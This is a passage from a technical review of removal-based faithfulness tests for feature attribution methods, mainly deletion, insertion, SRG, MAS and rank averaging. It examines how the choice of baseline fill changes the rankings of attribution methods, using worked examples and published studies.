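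A tester can still compare attribution methods on a single model, which is the main purpose of the test. But Picard and colleagues' published rankings use only the ordinary fills, and they do not check whether the constructed baseline favours attributions known to be correct. Their experiments show a better trade-off between their two measures, but not that the resulting rankings are more faithful.

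## The view that the score should not depend on the baseline

If testers cannot agree on a fill, they could look for a score that ranks attribution methods the same way with any reasonable fill. On this view, a fill may lower every method's score, but it shouldn't change which method comes top, and a good scoring procedure corrects for the fill's effect. Some researchers attempt this correction by combining the two removal orders into one score. Others run the test with many settings and average the ranks.

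### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues start from their reliability score, the area under the output curve for random removal. Call it R, and write MoRF and LeRF for an attribution's areas under the two removal orders. The attribution's gains over random ordering are then R − MoRF and LeRF − R. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two:

SRG = (LeRF − R) + (R − MoRF) = LeRF − MoRF.

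R cancels out. A random ordering scores zero on average, and higher is better.

Suppose a harsh fill quickly disrupts the classifier's predictions, giving an R of 0.20, while a gentle fill gives an R of 0.70. The table shows invented scores for two attributions, A and B.

| Score | Harsh fill | Gentle fill |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering (R) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A, most relevant first | 0.10 | 0.35 |
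| A, least relevant first | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A, SRG | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B, most relevant first | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| B, least relevant first | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| B, SRG | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The gentle fill raises A's MoRF area from 0.10 to 0.35, which makes A look much worse on MoRF alone. Its LeRF area rises by the same amount, so its SRG does not change.

The table also shows why a one-sided score can separate methods poorly. When the output is a probability, every area lies between 0 and 1, so an attribution can beat random ordering by at most R on MoRF and 1 − R on LeRF. With the harsh fill, these limits are 0.20 and 0.80. A leads B by 0.15 on LeRF but by only 0.02 on MoRF, where a small measurement error could reverse their order. With the gentle fill, the gap is larger on MoRF than on LeRF. The limit for SRG is 1 with every fill.

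Subtracting R cannot stabilise a ranking by itself, because it shifts every attribution's score by the same amount. Any improvement in the rankings must come from adding the scores from the two removal orders, which makes the result depend mostly on the order whose scores have more room to vary. With a harsh fill, that order is LeRF, but harsh fills also produce the images that the model handles worst. Blücher and colleagues point out this conflict for LeRF, and it applies to SRG too.

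Across their 40 set-ups, SRG produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 for MoRF and 23 for LeRF. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across set-ups was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain, 0.0128 for the LeRF gain and 0.0005 for SRG. The standard deviation was therefore about 0.11 for each gain and 0.02 for SRG. The three variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a set-up that raised one lowered the other by almost as much, as in the invented example.

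A stable score would also save computation. Blücher and colleagues ranked four pixel-level methods using SRG and a fast inpainting program. The order was relevance propagation, saliency, integrated gradients and gradient times input, and they got the same order using MoRF and a slow diffusion model.

### Why the fill can still decide the winner

The fill still affects the two remaining areas after R cancels. In the four-patch example, the correct ranking has an SRG of 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 with a black fill and 0.813 − 0.688 = 0.125 with a grey fill. The score halves because grey changes each patch half as much as black does.

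The winner can change too. The table shows SRG for the earlier linear model with weights 2 and 1 and input (0.6, 0.9).

| Fill | Ranking with feature 1 first | Ranking with feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Blücher and colleagues combine the two orders partly because Hama and colleagues had shown that deletion and insertion have the same best ranking in an additive model. But that ranking depends on the fill, so the best ranking for SRG does too.

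Blücher and colleagues' own comparison of Shapley values includes a reversal of this kind. Values computed with a mean-colour fill scored 0.04 better on SRG than those computed with classical inpainting when the test also used the mean colour, but 0.07 worse when the test used inpainting.

### The failed replication

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with ten fills and 12 attribution methods, using 14,000 heatmaps for a ResNet50. They found that its rankings were as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They say the fills in the earlier experiments did not remove enough information to expose the problem.

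The two groups certainly used very different fills. Only Blücher and colleagues used inpainting, and only Picard and colleagues used noise and scrambled images.

Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by leaving out the fills that remove the most information and checking whether the rankings settled. The earlier fills were also probably not all weak, since one of them, patches from training photos, sharply reduced the model's confidence in its original prediction. The disagreement may come partly from how the groups measure removal. Blücher and colleagues track the original class, while Picard and colleagues track the average logit. A patch from another photo can destroy the evidence for "dog" while adding evidence for "boat", so it may count as strong removal on the first measure and weak removal on the second.

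The experiments also differed in other ways. The later study compared twelve methods, which form 66 pairs, and the earlier study compared seven entries, which form 21, so near ties had more chances to swap in the later study. Picard and colleagues present their result as a chart of ranks, which shows neither the margins nor a count to compare with the 7 rankings. They also define their scores on logits instead of probabilities. Logits have no fixed limits, so the argument that SRG has equal room with every fill does not apply to their scores.

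The two studies are compatible if SRG corrects for how quickly a fill degrades the image overall but not for its effect on particular pixels. Blücher and colleagues' fills may have differed mainly in how quickly they degraded the image, and Picard and colleagues' mainly in their effects on particular pixels. The reversal in the linear model supports this reading. SRG can therefore reduce disagreement between set-ups, but the method it ranks first may not rank first with an untried fill.

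### Subtracting deletion from insertion

When insertion and deletion use the same fill, SRG is simply the insertion score minus the deletion score. The idea is older than the name. Blücher and colleagues credit Samek and colleagues with a similar measure that later work did not take up, and Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, introduced another version called DiffID. For each share δ of the pixels, it computes

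f(x with the lowest-ranked share δ replaced) − f(x with the highest-ranked share δ replaced),

and the score is the area under the resulting curve. (The paper's wording puts the lowest-ranked pixels in both terms, which would always give zero.)

Yang and colleagues replace pixels with the mean colour instead of black to avoid sharp edges. They argue that both altered images are unfamiliar to the model, so taking the difference partly cancels this effect. It would cancel completely only if both images disturbed the model equally, which is unlikely when the highest-ranked pixels form a compact object and the lowest-ranked ones are scattered over the background.

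They did not test DiffID with other fills. In Møller and colleagues' results, insertion-minus-deletion scores can change a lot with the fill even when the ranking of the methods does not.

The subtraction also determines which method ranks higher when insertion and deletion disagree. On ResNet-34, Yang and colleagues' own attribution method had a better insertion score than the plain gradient (0.547 against 0.487), but the gradient had a better deletion score (0.175 against 0.257). Subtracting deletion from insertion puts the gradient ahead, 0.312 to 0.290, even though Yang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperformed the others.

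DiffID is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the DiffID of integrated gradients rises from 0.156 to 0.304 when the method's own baseline changes from zero to blur. This comparison measures the robustness of the attribution method. Measuring the robustness of DiffID would require keeping the heatmaps fixed and changing the fill used to compute the score.

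### Scoring magnitudes as well as order

Deletion, insertion and SRG use the attributions only to rank the features. Adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution therefore leaves these scores unchanged, even though irrelevant pixels now get much more credit. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) proposes Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the pixels' effects on the model's output.

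At each step of an insertion test, MAS compares two numbers. The model response is the output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density response is the share of the attribution's total magnitude that belongs to the pixels restored so far. The penalty is the gap between them:

penalty = |model response − density response|.

If the top patch holds half of the attribution but restoring it brings the output 80% of the way up, the penalty at that step is 0.3. The insertion version of MAS subtracts the area under the penalty curve from the area under the model response curve. The deletion version adds the two areas, because a lower deletion score is better. A third version subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score.

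On a photo of a warplane, for example, the model response was 0.992 for a noisy heatmap and 0.975 for a cleaner one. Subtracting their penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave scores of 0.809 and 0.908, so the cleaner map scored higher.

To test the effect of the fill, Walker and colleagues replaced the usual blur (for insertion) and black (for deletion) with random values or the mean colour. They measured how well each score's new rankings of three attributions agreed with its original rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows their results averaged over two models, two image datasets and the two new fills.

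| Score | Without the penalty | With the penalty (MAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Deletion | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.39 | 0.50 |

MAS agreed better in all 24 comparisons, and Walker and colleagues describe it as 1.6 times more invariant to the baseline. Much of this advantage comes from comparing MAS with weak one-sided scores. The MAS difference is only about 1.3 times better than the plain difference, and an agreement of 0.50 still allows many reversals. The left column also gives some independent support for SRG, since plain insertion minus deletion agreed better on average than either score alone.

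Part of the improvement is automatic, because the density response is computed from the heatmap alone and changing the fill cannot affect it. A score that measured only how concentrated a heatmap is would be the same under every fill, even though computing it would not involve running the model.

MAS can also make the score more sensitive to the fill. In the linear model above, an attribution avoids the penalty only if its shares match the changes in output. The two features must get 57% and 43% of the attribution with a fill of 0, but 33% and 67% with a fill of 0.5. A change in the fill too small to alter the best order would still alter the best magnitudes.

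### Averaging ranks over many settings

Instead of designing a new score, a tester can keep an old one and average the ranks it gives. Wickstrøm and colleagues, who had shown how easily a choice of settings can favour one method, propose the Mean Resilience Rank as a defence. For M attribution methods and a set A of acceptable settings, it is

(1 / |A|) × Σ (rank of the method in setting a) / M, summed over all a in A,

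where |A| is the number of settings. The lowest score gets rank 0 and the highest gets rank M − 1, so for a deletion test a lower average is better. With three methods, the possible values in any one setting are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and a method that ranked at random would average 0.33.

The table shows the averages over 18 settings per dataset, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
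|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.33 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| All | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.41 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |

Relevance propagation ranks first overall, but it leads KernelSHAP by only 0.02, and all three averages are close to the value for random ranks. Some entries cannot be right, because a spread of zero means the method had the same rank in every setting, and its average must then be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, not 0.21 or 0.26.

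The large spreads matter more than the averages. Saliency's standard deviation of 0.33 on ImageNet is about the highest possible with three methods, so it must have ranked first or last in almost every setting, although its average of 0.41 makes it look consistently mediocre. Saliency came first in all four ImageNet settings for which Wickstrøm and colleagues print the scores, yet its ImageNet average is the worst of the three methods.

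Duan and colleagues combine rankings in a different way. Their Meta-Rank counts how often one attribution method beats another across the test cases. If method p beats method q in a proportion P of the cases, the scores κ should satisfy

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P)).

Winning 20 of 26 cases gives a score difference of log(20/6), or about 1.2, while winning half gives 0. Winning all 26 would give an infinite difference, so the formula needs an adjustment in that case. With eight methods there are 28 such equations for eight scores, which usually have no exact solution, so the final scores fit them only approximately.

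Duan and colleagues' 26 cases combine 13 model-dataset pairs with the two removal orders, but they do not vary the fill. They still expect a more diverse set of cases to neutralise missingness bias. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from case to case, but if the same fill favours the same method in every case, adding cases only makes the biased result look more certain.

Meta-Rank and SRG rank the four pixel-level methods they share in opposite orders. Meta-Rank's order, from best to worst, is gradient times input, integrated gradients, saliency and relevance propagation. The models, the photos and the size of the removed regions all differed, so the fill may not be the cause. But the reversal shows that a ranking that combines results from many settings can still depend on how its designers chose those settings.

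### What an average leaves out

An average rank depends on which fills the tester includes. Suppose method A beats method B with noise fills and B beats A with smooth ones. A has the better average rank with uniform noise, Gaussian noise and blur, the three fills that Wickstrøm and colleagues used, because two of the three are noise. If the tester adds black and the mean colour, three of the five fills are smooth and B has the better average rank.

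The other methods in the comparison matter too. If A beats B with two fills and loses with a third, A has the better average rank. Now add methods C and D, which rank below both A and B with the first two fills but between them with the third:

| Fill | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Fill 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Fill 2 | A, B, C, D |
| Fill 3 | B, C, D, A |

With ranks counted from 0, A's now add up to 3 and B's to 2, so B has the better average even though A still beats B with two of the three fills. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the averages depend on which methods are compared and that a poorly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier. A researcher who wants a particular method to win can choose the set of fills instead of a single fill.

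Combining scores can also hide differences that matter for a particular use. Suppose attribution A gains 0.30 over random ordering on MoRF and 0.10 on LeRF, while B gains 0.15 and 0.27. B has the higher SRG, 0.42 to 0.40. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan drives a diagnosis would still be better served by A, because it has twice B's gain on MoRF, which tests how well an attribution finds the regions whose removal lowers the output. An engineer who wants to discard irrelevant parts of an image would prefer B.

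Reporting the results for each fill separately avoids this problem. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for the image model VMamba, reports them this way for 1,000 photos. It fixes the mean colour in advance as the main fill, then repeats the test with blur on the same heatmaps. The method beats integrated gradients with both fills. This is a fairly mild check, because both fills are smooth and smooth fills tended to agree in Gevaert and colleagues' measurements. Still, readers can compare the two results and see whether the ranking of the methods changes.

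## The view that no baseline is neutral

Some researchers argue that a feature is important only relative to some alternative, so each baseline measures something different. They therefore reject the premise that all fills imperfectly measure the same thing, which would justify averaging over them. On this view, two fills may rank attribution methods differently and both rankings may be correct. Even an input that a particular model treats as empty is just one possible comparison.

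The idea comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites the finding that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" In a removal test, the choice of baseline determines Q.

### One applicant, four comparisons

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

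score = income + 2 × savings + 3 × years of credit history,

where income and savings are in thousands of dollars. An engineer with an income of 60, savings of 12 and 8 years of history scores 60 + 24 + 24 = 108. The average applicant has values of 55, 5 and 6, and the average engineer has 70, 11 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, half of all applicants earn 25 and half earn 85, half have savings of 3 and half have 7, and half have 5 years of history and half have 7.

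The table shows how far the score drops when a tester replaces one feature.

| Replacement | Question | Income | Savings | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | How many points does this value contribute? | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Average of all applicants | What sets this person apart from the average applicant? | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| A random applicant's value (average size of the change) | How much would someone else's value typically change the score? | 30 | 14 | 6 |
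| Average for the same job | What sets this person apart from other engineers? | −10 | 2 | 15 |

Income is the most important feature in the first and third rows, savings in the second and credit history in the fourth. An income of 60 makes up most of the score, is close to the average for all applicants and is low for an engineer, and these facts are compatible.

The second and third rows differ only because the third ignores the direction of each change. A random applicant's income lowers the score by 35 or raises it by 25, which averages to a drop of 5, the same as the second row. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found this kind of cancellation in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons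 behind that average.

The choice of baseline also determines which attribution wins a deletion test. Suppose attribution A ranks the features as income, savings, history, and B ranks them in the opposite order. The outputs after each removal are added up, and the lower total wins. If removed features are set to zero, A wins with 72 to B's 144. If they are set to the averages for engineers, B wins with 285 to A's 335. A's order is the best possible for the zero baseline and the worst for the engineer averages, and the reverse is true of B's.

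### Evidence from baselines inside attribution methods

Most of the published evidence for this view concerns the baseline inside an attribution method, not the one in the test.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on synthetic data with a known formula. One feature averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome. If the network has learned the formula, integrated gradients gives that feature an average attribution of 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the feature's mean. Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some give worse explanations.

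For most models, Shapley values also depend on the fill. A well-known theorem shows that they are the only way to divide credit that meets a short list of fairness conditions, but it assumes that the output for every subset of features is already known, and most models need a fill to produce that output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different fills lead to very different Shapley values for the same prediction.

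In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model squares a feature y and ignores a feature x. For an input where both are 5, a conditional fill credits each with 11.25, because in the data x is 5 only when y is 5. With a single fixed baseline, x gets no credit. They prove a new uniqueness theorem for the fixed-baseline version, but it does not determine which baseline to use. They suggest choosing one to suit the person who will use the explanation. For a refused loan applicant, the baseline can have the applicant's own age, so that age, which the applicant cannot change, gets no credit.

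Merrick and Taly extend the idea to random marginal fills. They prove that the resulting Shapley values are the average of the values computed against each reference input separately. Choosing a distribution therefore means choosing which reference inputs to compare with and how much weight to give each.

They tried this on a model of loan defaults, using a high-income borrower whose application it would reject. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, those attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11, so changing the comparison group does not always change the top-ranked feature.

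The choice of baseline can change an explanation. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained a credit model's prediction for a customer who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature when the baseline was all customers, but late payments and the use of available credit were more important when it was other defaulters. They also explained a model's estimate of a goalkeeper's market value. His score of 82 for reflexes raised the estimate a lot compared with all footballers, raised it less compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it compared with the most valuable goalkeepers.

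These results apply to removal tests most clearly in a linear model, where the attribution method and the test both measure wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). An attribution that correctly compares the engineer with other engineers gets the worst possible score on a test that replaces removed features with zeros. The score is low because the attribution and the test use different baselines, not because the attribution is wrong.

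### What each reference hides

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* goes through the common references for integrated gradients on photos and finds a drawback in each.

| Reference | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Black, or any other single colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit, even if they make up the object |
| The valid colour furthest from each pixel's own | No pixel matches its reference, but the reference contains a lot of information about the photo |
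| Blurred copy of the photo | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little credit |
| One image of random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get no credit |
| Many training photos, averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

The problem affects medical data as well as colours. Zero is a common default baseline, but a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal. If a patient's record did contain a blood sugar level of zero, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would attribute none of the model's prediction of high risk to blood sugar.

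Haug and colleagues sort baselines for tabular data by whether they are the same for every input (static) or depend on it (dynamic), and by whether they are the same each time they are computed (deterministic) or can vary (stochastic). In the loan example, zero and the average of all applicants are static, and the average for the applicant's job is dynamic. With that dynamic baseline, a score averaged over engineers and teachers combines comparisons with two different groups.

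Haug and colleagues' finding that no baseline was best on every dataset also concerns baselines inside attribution methods. Uniform noise and the most distant value often did no better as method baselines than a random ranking, although uniform noise had done well on photos. The researchers suspect that both baselines produce values unlike any in real tables. Their test always replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, so the results cannot show whether different fills make equally good tests.

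### Making the comparison part of the criterion

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, apply the argument to the tests themselves. They describe a faithfulness criterion as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

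faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], over comparisons ω drawn from ν,

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one and A combines the assessments. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the input without the selected features, and the assessment is the drop in output. Infidelity, another criterion, draws random changes to the input and penalises the squared gap between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this form, including sufficiency and insertion.

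They then show that criteria can conflict even when the baseline stays the same. In their example, a model takes four features, all equal to 1, and the tester removes a feature by setting it to 0. Each of three explanations comes first on one criterion:

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 14 |
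| Second | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 19 |

When criteria conflict, Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the one that fits the explanation's use, rather than looking for one that is correct in general. The reasons for the choice can come from what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it, or the purposes it serves. They advise evaluators to report which criterion they chose and why.

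They only partly support the view that each baseline tests a different question. They say that the reference for removed features may be part of what a criterion means in some settings, and only part of how testers measure it in others. In the second case, two baselines that give conflicting results are measures of the same thing, and at least one of them is a bad measure.

Their main example is loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. In their illustration, this profile was at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

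Shanklin and colleagues argue for using a profile that only just qualifies as the baseline. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. They also note that the official interpretation lists the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example of a benchmark. But it also lists the average among all applicants, so the rules alone don't determine which benchmark to use.

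Even with the reference fixed, a tester has to decide which features to replace together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice giving the two largest reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Correcting either of the omitted factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

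### Objections and replies

A benchmark can help people choose an attribution method if its designers pick one question and state it. Saying only that the choice depends on the question doesn't help much. A ranking for "comparison with the average applicant" is as definite as a ranking for "faithfulness", and users can see when it applies. They then have to know which comparison they want, and Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline takes extra effort.

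This reply works better for tables than for photos. A refused applicant may want a comparison with approved ones, but hardly anyone wants a comparison between a photo of a dog and a grey rectangle. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, advises users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Some fields have a natural answer, such as healthy tissue for tumour images or the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences, which the paper uses as one reference. For everyday photos, testers usually choose grey or blur because they want an empty image, and this view gives them little guidance on which to use.

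Testers can still reject a fill as defective if they have said what they want to know. A black fill can look like a mistake for handwritten digits because it can never credit the gap at the top of a 4, which is already black. The DeepLIFT paper chose black deliberately because it is the background. That is reasonable for finding out which strokes mattered, but it cannot show why the model predicted a 4 and not a 9.

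A fill can also set up a comparison that nobody would want. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave one person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. When they drew the reference values uniformly from the possible range, almost all of the attribution went to capital gains, even though this person, like more than 90% of the people in the data, had none. A uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the calculation compared this person with imaginary people who nearly all had capital gains.

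A more serious objection is that testers may not be able to learn anything from an image classifier's response to an out-of-distribution input. If grey and blur baselines rank two attribution methods differently, one or both rankings may be artefacts. Treating the baselines as tests of different questions does not help a tester tell which rankings, if any, are artefacts.

The view could also excuse arbitrary choices, since a researcher can pick the fill that makes a favourite method win and then think of a question to match it. Woźnica and colleagues show that a small change to the reference data can alter an explanation. They modified a heart disease dataset while keeping each feature's distribution almost the same. A plot of the model's average prediction against one feature showed a clear trend with the original data but not with the modified data. They conclude that an auditor should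 specify the data for an explanation.

Testers can apply the same safeguard by stating the intended comparison, the reason for it and the fill before they run the test. This doesn't guarantee a good choice, and a researcher who has run similar tests may already know which fill favours which method. But stating the reason in advance lets readers judge it separately from the result. If a bank states in advance that it wants to compare refused applicants with those who barely passed, an attribution's score on a zero-fill test is no longer evidence for or against using it in the bank's notices.

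## Where the views conflict, and tests with known answers

Supporters of each view have reasonable objections to the others, and tests on ordinary photos can't settle the disagreement because nobody knows the correct ranking of attribution methods for a real network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the paradox of explanation evaluation, because judging an explanation requires knowing how the model behaves, which is what people want to learn from the explanation. Hesse and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem.

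Researchers have partly avoided the paradox by building images or networks for which they know part of the answer, and by testing explanations that should fail.

### Unfamiliar input or leftover evidence

A fill can disturb the model because it looks unfamiliar, or it can leave behind some of the evidence that the tester meant to remove. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that the disturbance from an unfamiliar fill can make random masks look better than a real attribution. They ran a deletion test on ImageNet photos with six attribution methods and random masks, once with zeros as the fill and once with random noise. In the early steps, random masks lowered the output faster than Grad-CAM did. The three best methods, including saliency, removed scattered pixels, as random masks do, while the other three removed connected areas.

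Wang and Wang then tried to separate the effect of scatter from that of location. They took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked a random selection of them. These masks beat both Grad-CAM's order and fully random masks. Their lead over Grad-CAM was largest when they covered about half of those pixels, and it disappeared as they came to cover all of them, which made them identical to Grad-CAM's mask.

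Retraining experiments on bird photos suggest that scattered holes leave more usable evidence than a single rectangle of the same area, even though they reach more of the object. New classifiers did much better with the scattered holes. Scattered holes can still disturb an ordinary network more, so when they are filled with zeros or noise, the larger error probably comes from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

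Leftover evidence matters more with soft fills, such as the segment mean colours that left the dog in Sokol and Flach's example recognisable to the classifier. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, describe the same problem with blur. They found that removing larger patches greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but makes the test coarser.

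### Scores that depend on a second model

Filling hidden regions with an inpainting model leaves the classifier unchanged, but it can make the score depend on features that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier uses only the snow in a photo, and sled tracks help the inpainting model predict that the hidden ground was snowy. Once the snow is hidden, removing the tracks may change the fill from snow to grass, which lowers the classifier's output. With a fixed grey fill, removing the tracks could not change the output.

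The more basic drawback of retraining is that it replaces the classifier itself. Cai and colleagues also raise a more specific objection to Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with negative attributions, which can be very informative, stay in the image longest.

For example, suppose pointed ears add 1 to a network's raw score for "husky" and 2 to its score for "wolf". If the scores are otherwise equal, the ears lower the probability of "husky" from 0.50 to 0.27. A correct attribution for that probability gives the ears a negative value, so ROAR leaves them in the photo and a new classifier can use them to recognise huskies. The attribution then does poorly on ROAR even though it is correct.

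The sign issue fits Hooker and colleagues' results, because the two variants that beat random ordering, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, never produce negative values. But ROAR's bias towards compact masks could also explain their success.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features, replacing the rest, and fine-tuning the original model instead of training a new one. In the fastest version, they adjust only the final classification layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual number of epochs. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves the hidden layers of the model under test unchanged.

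A companion test removes features in order of the absolute value of their attributions. The table shows the area between the two tests' accuracy curves, and higher is better. STL-10 is another photo collection, and Swin is a type of vision transformer.

| Attribution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
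| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues take the order of the methods on the three small datasets as support for their tests because it matches what they expected from theory, but theory does not give the correct ranking for a particular network. Integrated gradients also used the fill as its baseline in these experiments, which may have helped that method.

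When integrated gradients did little better than random ordering on Swin, Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method rather than the test. They suggest that the gradient was saturated along much of the path from the baseline, or that the effects of interacting features cancelled out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², for instance, integrated gradients gives both features zero credit at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one alone would change the output. A version that averages over noisy copies scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks, which fits this explanation. But the comparison can't reveal a bad test if agreement with theory counts in favour of the test and disagreement counts against the attribution method.

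Keeping features instead of removing them also reverses the effect of mask leakage. If the shape of the kept area reveals the class, the fine-tuned model becomes more accurate and the attribution gets a better score. An attribution that marked the left side of every cat photo and the right side of every dog photo could score well without providing any information about the original model.

### Stable rankings and correct rankings

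Researchers often judge a test by whether its rankings agree across fills, removal orders or networks, but a test can also be consistently wrong.

The steady insertion rankings that Picard and colleagues found on a ResNet50 may be an example. In a linear model, insertion and deletion depend on the baseline in the same way, so insertion rankings should be no steadier than deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues' explanation is that insertion favours attribution methods that make its unfamiliar starting image familiar in the fewest steps. If the same methods do this quickly with every fill, the ranking is stable but mainly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images.

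*Making Sense of Dependence* suggests another consistent bias, in which insertion tests favour spread-out maps because these restore more secondary information early in the test. Deletion tests instead favour maps that pick out small regions sharply. Such a bias could keep a ranking stable without making it more faithful.

To support their explanation, Picard and colleagues marked the steps in which each test accumulates 80% of its area, a cut-off they chose, and looked at how far the images in those steps were from the training data. They found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data.

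If they counted from the start of each test, as their description suggests, this method exaggerates the contrast. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 during insertion and falls steadily from 1 to 0 during deletion. In both tests, images that are more than half fill account for 25% of the area. But reaching 80% of the area takes 89% of the steps in insertion and only 55% in deletion, because the insertion curve starts low and the deletion curve starts high.

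A fairer count would still leave some of the contrast. If the output reaches its maximum once the top 20% of pixels are restored and then stays there, images in which fill covers more than half the pixels contribute 44% of the area under the insertion curve. If the output falls to zero once the top 20% of pixels are removed, all of the area under the deletion curve comes from images that keep at least 80% of their original pixels.

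Picard and colleagues' distance measure also lacks a threshold beyond which an image counts as out-of-distribution. They could have set one from new photos, for example at the distance that 95% of them fall within. Even a large distance doesn't prove that the network's response is arbitrary. Their measurements support the claim that insertion relies more on unfamiliar images, but they don't establish that 80% of its score is unreliable or show directly that unfamiliarity causes the stable rankings.

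The choice of attribution methods can also affect whether a test looks stable. In Wang and Wang's 2024 measurements, zeros, the mean colour and blur gave completely different deletion scores for saliency and integrated gradients. For Grad-CAM, the scores for zeros and blur differed much less. A researcher who tested only coarse maps like Grad-CAM's might conclude that the fill hardly matters. Wang and Wang call it circular to validate a test with the methods it is meant to evaluate.

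Another approach is to search for the removal order with the best possible deletion score. Checking every order is impractical because even 16 patches can be removed in about 21 trillion orders. Simulated annealing instead swaps two patches repeatedly, accepting worse scores less often as the search goes on. This finds a near-optimal order without relying on an existing attribution method. But the best order depends on the fill, so it shows what scores well on a particular test, not which fill makes the test faithful.

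### Dummy explanations

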